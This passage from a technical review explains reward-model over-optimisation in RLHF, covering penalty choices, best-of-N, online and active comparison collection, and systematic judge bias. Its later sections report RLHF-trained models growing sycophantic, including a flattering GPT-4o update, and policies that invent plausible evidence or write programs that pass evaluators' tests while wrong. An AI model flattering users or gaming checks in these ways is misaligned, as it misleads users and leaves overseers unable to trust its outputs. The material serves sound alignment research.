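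The earlier example with learned rewards of 1, 0 and 2 shows the difference. Only option 1 has any true reward, and the reference policy rarely chooses option 3. With each penalty at the strength that gives the highest true reward, the ideal policies are:

| Penalty | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\beta=0.45$ | 34.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% | 0.35 |
| Chi-squared, $\beta=0.12$ | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 0.83 |

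Under the KL penalty, option 3 becomes common before the policy has moved most of its probability to option 1. The chi-squared penalty prevents this by slowing the rise in option 3's probability, but if $\beta$ falls to 0.01, the policy chooses option 3 every time.

Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper applies the idea to DPO by replacing the logarithm $\ln z$ of each probability ratio $z$ with $z+\ln z$, and by limiting the size of the resulting score differences. The researchers trained a policy with 1 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries and measured its win rate against a baseline, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge:

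| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO | With the chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the two methods were statistically tied. The chi-squared penalty mainly protected against poor settings. Part of this protection came from weaker optimisation, because the same $\beta$ kept the policy closer to where it started.

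The cost depends on how far the best policy is from the reference policy. If $C^*$ is the value of $C$ for the best policy, the proven bound on the shortfall after $m$ comparisons is, apart from constants,

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{m}}+\beta C^*+\frac{1}{\beta m}.$$

The middle term is the improvement lost to the penalty, and the last is the remaining over-optimisation. The best $\beta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{mC^*}$, but nobody knows $C^*$ in advance. Making $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt m$ is safe, but if $C^*$ is 100, the bound becomes about ten times as large.

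### Best-of-N when N is too large

With best-of-N, the only way to limit the optimiser is to limit N. In the three-option example, option 3 wins whenever it appears among the draws:

| Number of draws | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 23 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.01 |

The first few draws help because they are likely to include option 1. Further draws mostly raise the chance of including option 3.

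Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that this can happen however small the reward model's typical error $\varepsilon$ is. In the worst case, the shortfall from a good policy grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. Even with the best choice of N, the shortfall can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves order $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Best-of-N comes close to the best possible result if no output is more than a modest number of times as likely under the good policy as under the reference policy, and N is slightly larger than that number. The right N may differ from prompt to prompt, and the developer may have no way to know it.

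Their alternative keeps the benefit of many draws by sampling from the ideal policy under a chi-squared penalty:

1. Draw N outputs and find the value of $c$ for which the average of $\max(0,(r-c)/\beta)$ is 1.
2. Draw a fresh set of outputs and go through them one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to $\max(0,(r-c)/\beta)$. Return the first one accepted.

A larger N makes this a better approximation of the ideal policy without strengthening the optimisation, which only $\beta$ controls. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy kept rising or levelled off. The new method needs more draws than best-of-N, of order $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, or about 100 instead of 22 for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

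The new method also gives up more reward when the reward model is right. In the three-option example with $\beta=0.12$, its true reward approaches 0.83 as N grows, while best-of-500 gets almost nothing. But if option 3 really were worth 2, the new method would average only 1.17, compared with 1.99 for best-of-500.

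## Collecting new comparisons during optimisation

A developer who can still ask judges for comparisons can have them compare outputs of the partly optimised policy instead of limiting optimisation. The reward model can then learn about the outputs it now has to score. As in preferential Bayesian optimisation, an output that it scores too highly then appears in a comparison and loses.

### Learning a backflip from 900 comparisons

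Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such a loop to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acted in its environment, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn more learned reward.
2. The system cut clips of one to two seconds from the policy's behaviour and showed them to a person in pairs.
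3. Training updated the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a clip's score is the sum of the learned rewards at each moment of the clip. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so a careless answer could not cause a very large score difference.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
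| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
| Eight standard robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but a failure to pass the first level of Qbert |

People typically took three to five seconds per comparison. The system asked for comparisons at a rate inversely proportional to the training time so far, so each doubling of the training time added roughly the same number. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and left some comparisons for behaviour that appeared only later.

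The researchers also tried gathering all the comparisons at the beginning, using a simulated judge that knew the true reward. With the same number of comparisons as the full loop, the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes optimised a reward model that had captured only part of the true reward, so it learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

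This is a hard test of collecting comparisons before optimisation, because the early clips came from a policy that had barely begun to learn. A language model's reference policy already writes sensible answers, so early comparisons of its outputs are more useful.

### What retraining should add

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model as the policy moves. Suppose a policy travels a total distance $d$, the square root of its KL divergence, in $k$ equal rounds. Each round has a new reward model and covers a distance of $d/k$. If every round follows the same formula, the total true reward is

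$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(a-b\ln\frac dk\right)=d\,(a-b\ln d)+b\,d\ln k.$$

Retraining therefore adds $b\,d\ln k$. Under Gao and colleagues' interpretation of the two constants, retraining reduces the loss from wrong extrapolation but not the loss from independent random errors.

With invented values of $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, the true reward from a single round peaks at 1.5, at a distance of 7.4. Covering the same distance in four rounds gives a true reward of 3.5. If each of the four rounds instead runs to its own peak, the total distance and the total true reward are both four times those of a single round.

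That last result is too good to hold for many rounds, since it implies that every round adds as much as the first. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances from successive rounds can be added together. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds, because their formula should break down at very short distances.

The estimate also leaves out the number of comparisons needed. Keeping $b$ constant probably requires about as many new comparisons in each round as in the first. If a developer instead divides a fixed number among the rounds, each reward model learns from fewer comparisons, unless the developer also reuses the old ones.

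### Four rounds in practice

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the gold model compared the two answers to each prompt. They then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

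The best method pooled the comparisons from all the rounds and restarted the policy from the reference policy each time. Its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest 1,000 comparisons, or a mixture of 1,000 from all rounds, worked less well. All three methods required collecting the same 4,000 judgements by the end, so there was little reason to discard the old ones.

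Fresh comparisons helped even when the training set did not grow. Beyond about 200 nats, the true reward of the first-round policies became negative. It stayed positive for fourth-round policies whose reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, although this setting had four runs instead of the usual eight. The first-round reward model was also trained on 1,000 comparisons, so the difference came from which outputs were compared. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the reference policy's outputs, so it does not show how much better four rounds are than one large batch.

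The gains shrank with each round and had mostly levelled off after three. A little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. This contradicts the idea that every round adds as much as the first, but it is not a clean test of Gao and colleagues' formula, which describes short rounds that continue from the previous policy. Wolf and colleagues instead ran each round for 6,000 training steps with a very weak KL penalty. When they continued from the previous policy, it had often already over-optimised, and better reward models in later rounds could not correct this. Restarting from the reference policy avoids the problem but repeats much of the training.

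### Updating after every 64 comparisons

A loop can also update both models continuously. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did this at Google DeepMind with a Gemma language model of 9 billion parameters. The judge was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. It gave its answers at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so they included realistic disagreement. The researchers had 200,000 training prompts and used each for one comparison. They compared four methods:

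- **Offline:** gather all the comparisons from the starting policy, train the reward model, then optimise the policy.
- **Periodic:** repeat the offline method after every 25,600 comparisons, collecting each new batch from the latest policy and training on all the batches so far.
- **Online:** adjust the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, choosing the pairs at random.
- **Information-directed:** do the same, but choose the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain.

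For each prompt, the information-directed method draws 16 responses from the current policy, which form 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to one large shared network, predicts the outcome of each pair. The method sends the judge the pair for which the predicted probabilities vary most. If half the members give the first response a 10% chance of winning and half give it 90%, the variance is 0.16. If they all give it 50%, the variance is zero, because they all rate the two responses as equally good. The small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

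One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A judge's choice between those would have given the reward model almost no information. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. To prevent this, the researchers added a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the training signal. If the reward model gives response $y$ a probability $p$ of beating $y'$, training changes the probability of producing $y$ in proportion to

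$$p-\tfrac12+\varepsilon.$$

Without the constant $\varepsilon$, $p=0.7$ gives the two responses signals of +0.2 and −0.2. Adding $\varepsilon=0.05$ (an invented value) changes them to +0.25 and −0.15, so training on balance reinforces what the policy already writes. The constant plausibly helps because it weakens the push against losing responses, which can move probability to text that the policy has never produced and nobody has compared. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

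Unusually, the KL penalty in this loop pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent versions. This limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the starting policy. The loop therefore depends on new comparisons to keep the reward model accurate.

### How to read the tenfold gain

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method with 200,000. Choosing the pairs accounts for only part of this reduction. Updating online also contributed, since the online method with random pairs did much better than the offline one.

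Some of the online method's advantage may also come from training the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, while the offline method trained on random pairs. Comparing the online and information-directed methods better isolates the effect of choosing pairs, because the two share nearly everything except that choice and the ensemble needed to make it. The information-directed method also did better in that comparison, but Asghari and colleagues give the tenfold figure only for all the changes combined. They put the savings in earlier work on active exploration at two- to fivefold.

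They also project that 1 million comparisons with their method would match 1 billion gathered beforehand. No experiment came near these numbers. The projection fits each method's win rate with the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac na\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that method, and then extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset. Under this formula, the number of offline comparisons needed to match $n$ online ones grows as a power of $n$. To go from a tenfold saving at 20,000 to a thousandfold saving at 1 million, the power must be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, 1 million online comparisons would match about 230 million offline ones. The formula also assumes that both win rates would eventually reach 100%.

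As in other experiments with gold reward models, the same simulated judge supplied the training comparisons and measured the results, so the reduction in comparisons might be different with human judges.

### Whether the policy explores enough by itself

Choosing uncertain pairs is a form of exploration, and several theorists argue that a loop with a KL penalty may not need exploration. The simple alternative is greedy sampling, which fits the reward model, finds the optimal policy for the model's current scores and collects the next comparison from that policy.

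Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the total regret of greedy sampling grows only as $\log T$ over $T$ comparisons, where regret is the shortfall from the ideal policy, counting the KL penalty. In their version, the current policy generates one response in each pair and the reference policy generates the other.

The proof relies on the formula for the ideal policy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $e^{r/\beta}$ and the constant $Z$ both lie between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. Any estimate of the reward can therefore raise or lower a response's probability by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the reference policy. With $\beta=1$, even a badly wrong reward model leaves every response at least 1/7.4 as likely as under the true ideal policy, so good responses keep appearing and the comparisons correct the error.

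The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty gets smaller. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, proved a bound for greedy sampling under the Bradley-Terry model and compared it with a bound for methods that add a bonus for uncertainty. Apart from factors that the two bounds share, they are

$$e^{2/\beta}\log T\quad\text{for greedy sampling}\qquad\text{and}\qquad D\quad\text{with a bonus}.$$

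$D$ is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often estimates that fit all the earlier outputs can still be wrong about a new one. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, $D$ is roughly the number of features. For 20,000 comparisons, the greedy expression is about 73 with $\beta=1$ and about 5 billion with $\beta=0.1$. Greedy sampling therefore has a better guarantee than methods with a bonus when the penalty is strong, and a worse one when it is weak.

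Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but the method with a bonus did better when the penalty was weak. The simulation had only three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and the learner received numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* reaches a stronger conclusion by judging the reward model only on whether it ranks the best response first. By this measure, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long greedy collection continues. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidate rewards and that the best response under each candidate beats the others by a clear margin. In a simulation with six possible responses, regret per comparison was close to zero well before the hundredth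 comparison.

Under the same assumptions, however, comparisons gathered entirely from the reference policy also identify the best response, with an error that shrinks exponentially. This is plausible when there are six responses and the reference policy produces each equally often, but much less so for long answers, where it may almost never produce the best one.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that relying on the policy's own randomness is inefficient in such cases. This need not conflict with the results for greedy sampling, which measure regret against a policy that must itself stay close to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces an excellent answer once in a million attempts. With $\beta=1$, the ideal policy produces it at most 2.7 times in a million, so never discovering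 it adds almost no regret. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy could produce it about 2% of the time, so missing it could add substantial regret. The case for deliberate exploration is therefore strongest when the developer wants the policy to move far from the reference policy.

### Adding a bonus for unfamiliar outputs

DEPO, a method from Zhang, Tang and their co-authors, adds such a bonus to online DPO, which repeatedly collects comparisons from the latest policy and trains on them. The bonus is large for pairs of responses that differ in ways earlier comparisons have rarely tested. Pessimistic methods subtract almost the same quantity from the learned reward, but DEPO can add it because new comparisons will correct any mistake.

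The researchers trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. On new prompts like those in training, DEPO's win rate was 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for plain online DPO. On a more general set of prompts, the figures were 92.8% and 91.2%. DEPO's lead of 1.6 points on both sets is small compared with the gain from the third round of comparisons, which raised plain DPO's win rates by 5.9 and 4.1 points.

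The gains were larger in a test on programming problems, where running the programs replaced the judge:

| Difficulty | Before training | Online DPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 56.1% | 57.6% | 62.5% |
| Medium | 3.8% | 14.5% | 18.8% |
| Hard | 6.9% | 8.7% | 9.7% |

The gain from exploration was smallest on the hard problems, although exploration might be expected to help most when good outputs are rare. One possible reason is that comparing two programs that both fail every test provides little information, however different they are.

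### Asking the judge only about disputed prompts

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) reduces the number of judgements by selecting which prompts need a judge. For each prompt, the current policy generates 20 responses, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. AERO measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which is zero if all the models agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses. It then divides each batch of prompts into high- and low-disagreement groups.

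The judge sees only prompts from the first group. For the other prompts, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about, and the policy trains on that label. The reward models never train on these labels, because doing so could reinforce their mistakes.

The table shows final results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a separate language model judges the answers. The win rates are corrected for answer length. SEA is an earlier method that chooses informative pairs but does not use disagreement to decide which prompts go to the judge.

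| Starting model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% (64,000 judgements) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

AERO used less than half as many judgements as online DPO and achieved higher win rates. Its win rates on the two Llama models were practically the same as SEA's, but it used 33% and 40% fewer judgements. Online DPO also collects comparisons from the latest policy, so doing this does not explain AERO's advantage over it.

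Singhal and colleagues also tried sending the judge the same proportion of prompts as AERO, but chosen at random. This gave worse results for a given number of judgements in all three runs, so the choice of prompts mattered. The judge was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question. With human judges, some of the disagreement would concern pairs on which people also disagree, so the saving might be smaller.

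### When choosing the pairs pays

Collecting some comparisons from the optimised policy is worthwhile whenever the policy will move far from the reference policy. Whether choosing those comparisons actively saves money depends mainly on the cost of a judgement. Active selection can mean generating 16 or 20 responses per prompt instead of two, which takes much more computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about \$25 in computing and \$36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so halving the number of comparisons would have saved only \$18. With long answers or expert judges, the savings in labour can easily exceed the cost of the extra computing.

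The uncertainty estimates also have to be good enough to guide the choice of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues chose the clips for which the predictions of an ensemble of three reward models differed most, a method they called a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random. Asghari and colleagues succeeded with an ensemble of 100, which suggests that better estimates help, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to ensemble size.

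As in ranking a fixed list, choosing which pairs to compare saves the most comparisons when the results of many are already predictable. This is common late in training, when a policy often writes 16 versions of the same answer. At the start, the reward model can predict few results, so almost any comparison is informative. A developer with only a few hundred comparisons may therefore do just as well with random pairs.

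Continuous updating is also harder with people than with a simulated judge. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 means stopping for answers more than 300 times. Three or four large rounds are much easier to organise, and in Wolf and colleagues' experiment they produced most of the available improvement. A sensible order is to start with such rounds, pool all the comparisons, and add active selection if judging is still the main expense. Every round should include some randomly chosen pairs kept for testing, because a reward model's accuracy on pairs selected for difficulty is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary ones.

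## Errors that more comparisons do not remove

Asking judges to compare the policy's latest outputs corrects the reward model only if they choose the better output more than half the time. If most judges make the same mistake, the new comparisons will contain it too.

### Random and systematic error

Random errors, such as a tired judge clicking the wrong button, are as likely to favour one output as the other, so they largely cancel out over many comparisons. A systematic error favours the same kind of output every time, so more comparisons do not remove it.

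Suppose a correct answer deserves a Bradley-Terry score 0.2 points above a wrong one, so it should win 55% of comparisons. But the wrong answer sounds more confident, which adds 0.4 points to its apparent score, and judges prefer it 55% of the time instead. After $m$ comparisons, the average squared error in the fitted score difference is about

$$0.4^2+\frac4m.$$

The first term is the systematic error and the second is the random error. The size of the random error depends on the Fisher information of each comparison, which is about 1/4 near a tie.

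| Comparisons | Random error | Total error | Chance that the wrong answer gets the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.40 | Almost 100% |

Beyond 25 comparisons, the systematic error is larger than the random error, and more data mainly makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. After 25 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the correct answer's lead runs from about −1.0 to 0.6, which includes the true value of 0.2. After 10,000, it runs from −0.24 to −0.16, which excludes the true value.

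If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the ideal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$ gives the wrong one 88% of the time. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because the uncertainty it subtracts shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. Held-back comparisons from the same judges don't reveal the problem either.

### One score for people who disagree

Combining judges' answers in a reward model can also produce a misleading score, even when each judge answers correctly for themselves. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies choices that depend on information missing from the reward model's data, such as who the judge is. With unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and a separate score for every output, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank outputs by Borda count, a voting rule equivalent here to ranking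 them by win rate.

This follows because the best-fitting scores match each output's expected wins to its actual wins, whether or not anyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

An example from the same paper shows how the winner can differ from the option with the highest average utility, where utility means how much an option is worth to a person. Three groups of people judge three options:

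| Option | Utility for 60% of people | For 30% | For 10% | Average utility | Win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.03 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% | 0 |

Option A beats options B and C 60% of the time each. B beats C 90% of the time, which gives B the highest overall win rate. An optimiser therefore picks B, although B's average utility is less than half of A's. The fitted scores predict that B beats A 54% of the time, but the actual rate is 40%. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, so no scores could fit them exactly.

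The winner also depends on which other outputs the judges see. If the set includes two near-copies of B that tie with it, B's win rate falls to 57.5% and A comes first. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that language models often produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and co-workers that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours.

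Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking still matches average utility when people disagree, provided that their departures from the average are independent and identically distributed for every output. The ranking can differ from average utility when some outputs divide people more than others. Average utility is also only one reasonable goal. Borda count favours compromises, which protects people from a minority with extreme preferences but can neglect a minority with a lot at stake. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are wealthy and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the students who need them.

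### What a second question can reveal

No method can always recover average utility from simple comparisons. Suppose everyone gives option A a utility of 0, while half the people give B a utility of 3 and the other half give it −1, so B is better on average. If the two groups instead give B utilities of 1 and −3, A is better on average. In both cases half the people choose A and half choose B, so the data are identical.

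Noisy answers can help, because a person who wavers between two options reveals that the difference is small. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for judges whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with those utilities multiplied by a constant $\eta$. A larger $\eta$ means more consistent answers. With one comparison per judge, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable average utility is at least about $\eta/2$ times what the method delivers. For optimising the fitted score, this worst-case ratio lies between about $\eta$ and the order of $\eta^2$.

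Nash learning from human feedback achieves the $\eta/2$ limit. It drops the single score and looks for a policy whose outputs would not lose to any other policy's more than half the time. In the example with three options, it always chooses A. But it would not help the low-income students, because with only two options it follows the majority.

Other responses collect more information from each person. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per judge can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, under mild conditions on the structure of those preferences. They also mention asking people to choose the best of three outputs and recording how long each choice takes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a less optimistic result, that identifying the types of judge requires rankings of at least three outputs. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference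 Modeling* (2026) tries to infer each new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes policies that reflect the population's preferences proportionally.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method learns a range of possible scores for each output, so a developer can favour outputs whose lowest plausible score is still good. They tested it on comparisons in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. The best version of the new method reduced this to 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

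### Length, jargon and flattery

Many judges share a bias towards certain styles. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting instead.

Reward models can exaggerate such tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) edited answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more structured or heavier in jargon, and compared reward models' preferences with people's. The mismatch was about 15% for structure and over 50% for vagueness and jargon. More comparisons might correct the bias that the reward model adds, but not the bias that people already have.

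Flattery is harder to deal with because people often like it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a 2023 analysis by Sharma and co-workers, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked to AI models about their conflicts with other people. They rated a flattering model higher for quality and trust than a less flattering one and were more likely to want to use it again, but it made them less willing to repair the conflict.

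Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a policy agree with users' false beliefs more often. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, this happens exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the learned reward, is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When the penalty is strong, comparing the average learned rewards is enough. Unlimited comparisons do not help, because a reward model that perfectly fits the choices of biased judges reproduces their bias.

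One study tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Best-of-N, which picks the highest-reward answer from N samples, made agreement more common on these questions as N increased. It made agreement less common on the others, so optimisation can reduce flattery where the reward model favours the truth.

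Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep agreement with false beliefs at its original level. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they did not test the correction in training.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether optimisation makes mistakes harder for people to spot. They trained policies to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes for each program. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. The table shows how often people accepted outputs that were wrong:

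| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained policies invented more plausible evidence and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. The evaluators used the full three minutes on both sets of answers and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

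However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the study's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward models for the question task never saw the story. The policy saw so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could learn little beyond sounding right. When they supplied the full story and used a newer language model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

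The original numbers are therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, and better evidence about an extreme case in which the reward cannot depend on whether an answer is true.

### Two deployed chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

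Before the release, a few users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. A larger trial would probably have given the same misleading result with more confidence. The ratings were not pairwise comparisons, and OpenAI did not isolate their effect, but the case shows that testing a policy on the people it has learned to please can miss its faults.

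*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict among users of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that might distort someone's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations were severe cases. But in separate data from users who had chosen to leave ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier response higher. The researchers acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI.

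### When judges cannot tell

Judges who cannot tell which of two answers is correct have to go by something else. Suppose a judge spots the mistake in a share $q$ of pairs and then always chooses the correct answer. In the remaining pairs, the judge chooses the wrong answer 80% of the time because it sounds more confident. The correct answer wins with probability

$$q+0.2(1-q).$$

Suppose a judge compares a correct answer with a wrong one, and always picks the correct answer if they spot the mistake but only 20% of the time if they miss it. A judge who spots 60% of mistakes then picks the correct answer 68% of the time, but one who spots 20% picks it only 36% of the time. If the judge spots fewer than 37.5% of mistakes, the reward model learns to score wrong answers above correct ones, however many comparisons it is trained on. Optimisation can lower the share of mistakes that judges spot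 by favouring the kinds they miss.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report that people who checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models correctly classified 75.1% of them as accurate or inaccurate. Taking the majority verdict from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence raised this to 80.6%. If the raters' errors had been independent and every sentence equally difficult, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Many of the errors were therefore on sentences that several people got wrong, where adding more raters helps little.

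An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Jain and colleagues then gave people only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the search results and quotations that the AI had found raised it further, to 91.3%.

Showing raters the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. Showing them search results helped at first, but stopped helping as they gained practice. Jain and colleagues also describe mixed results from other kinds of help. CriticGPT, an AI that points out mistakes, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone. Debates between AIs helped only when the debaters had information that the judge did not.

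### Better comparisons or more of them

Better questions, expert judges and rewards that a program can check could all reduce systematic error. The evidence is strongest for giving judges better information. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, labels made with the help of web searches and code execution improved the reward model far more than ordinary labels did. In the example with three options, asking how much better the winner is, as in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, could also reveal that most people value A highly.

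There is less evidence that expertise alone is enough. OpenAI's testers noticed something that ordinary users missed, but that is one case, and the testers did not identify the problem as flattery. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers, because people may favour answers that share their mistaken beliefs.

Checkable rewards work well when the check is thorough. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the policies became more accurate and misled people far less often. But their reward for passing two simple tests, which was also checkable, produced programs that passed simple tests without being correct. For qualities such as style or tact, there may be no program that can check them.

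Careful judging costs more, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether it is worth having fewer comparisons. In the example of the confident wrong answer, suppose careful judging reduces the systematic error from 0.4 to 0.1 but costs ten times as much per comparison. For the price of $m$ quick comparisons, the squared error is $0.16+4/m$ with quick judging and $0.01+40/m$ with careful judging. Careful judging is more accurate once the budget would pay for more than 240 quick comparisons. If it would pay for 1,000, the squared error is 0.164 with quick judging and 0.05 with careful judging.

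A developer can estimate the size of the systematic error by including some pairs for which specialists have already established the right answer. If judges usually choose the wrong answer when it sounds more confident than the right one, the developer should spend the next part of the budget on better judging.
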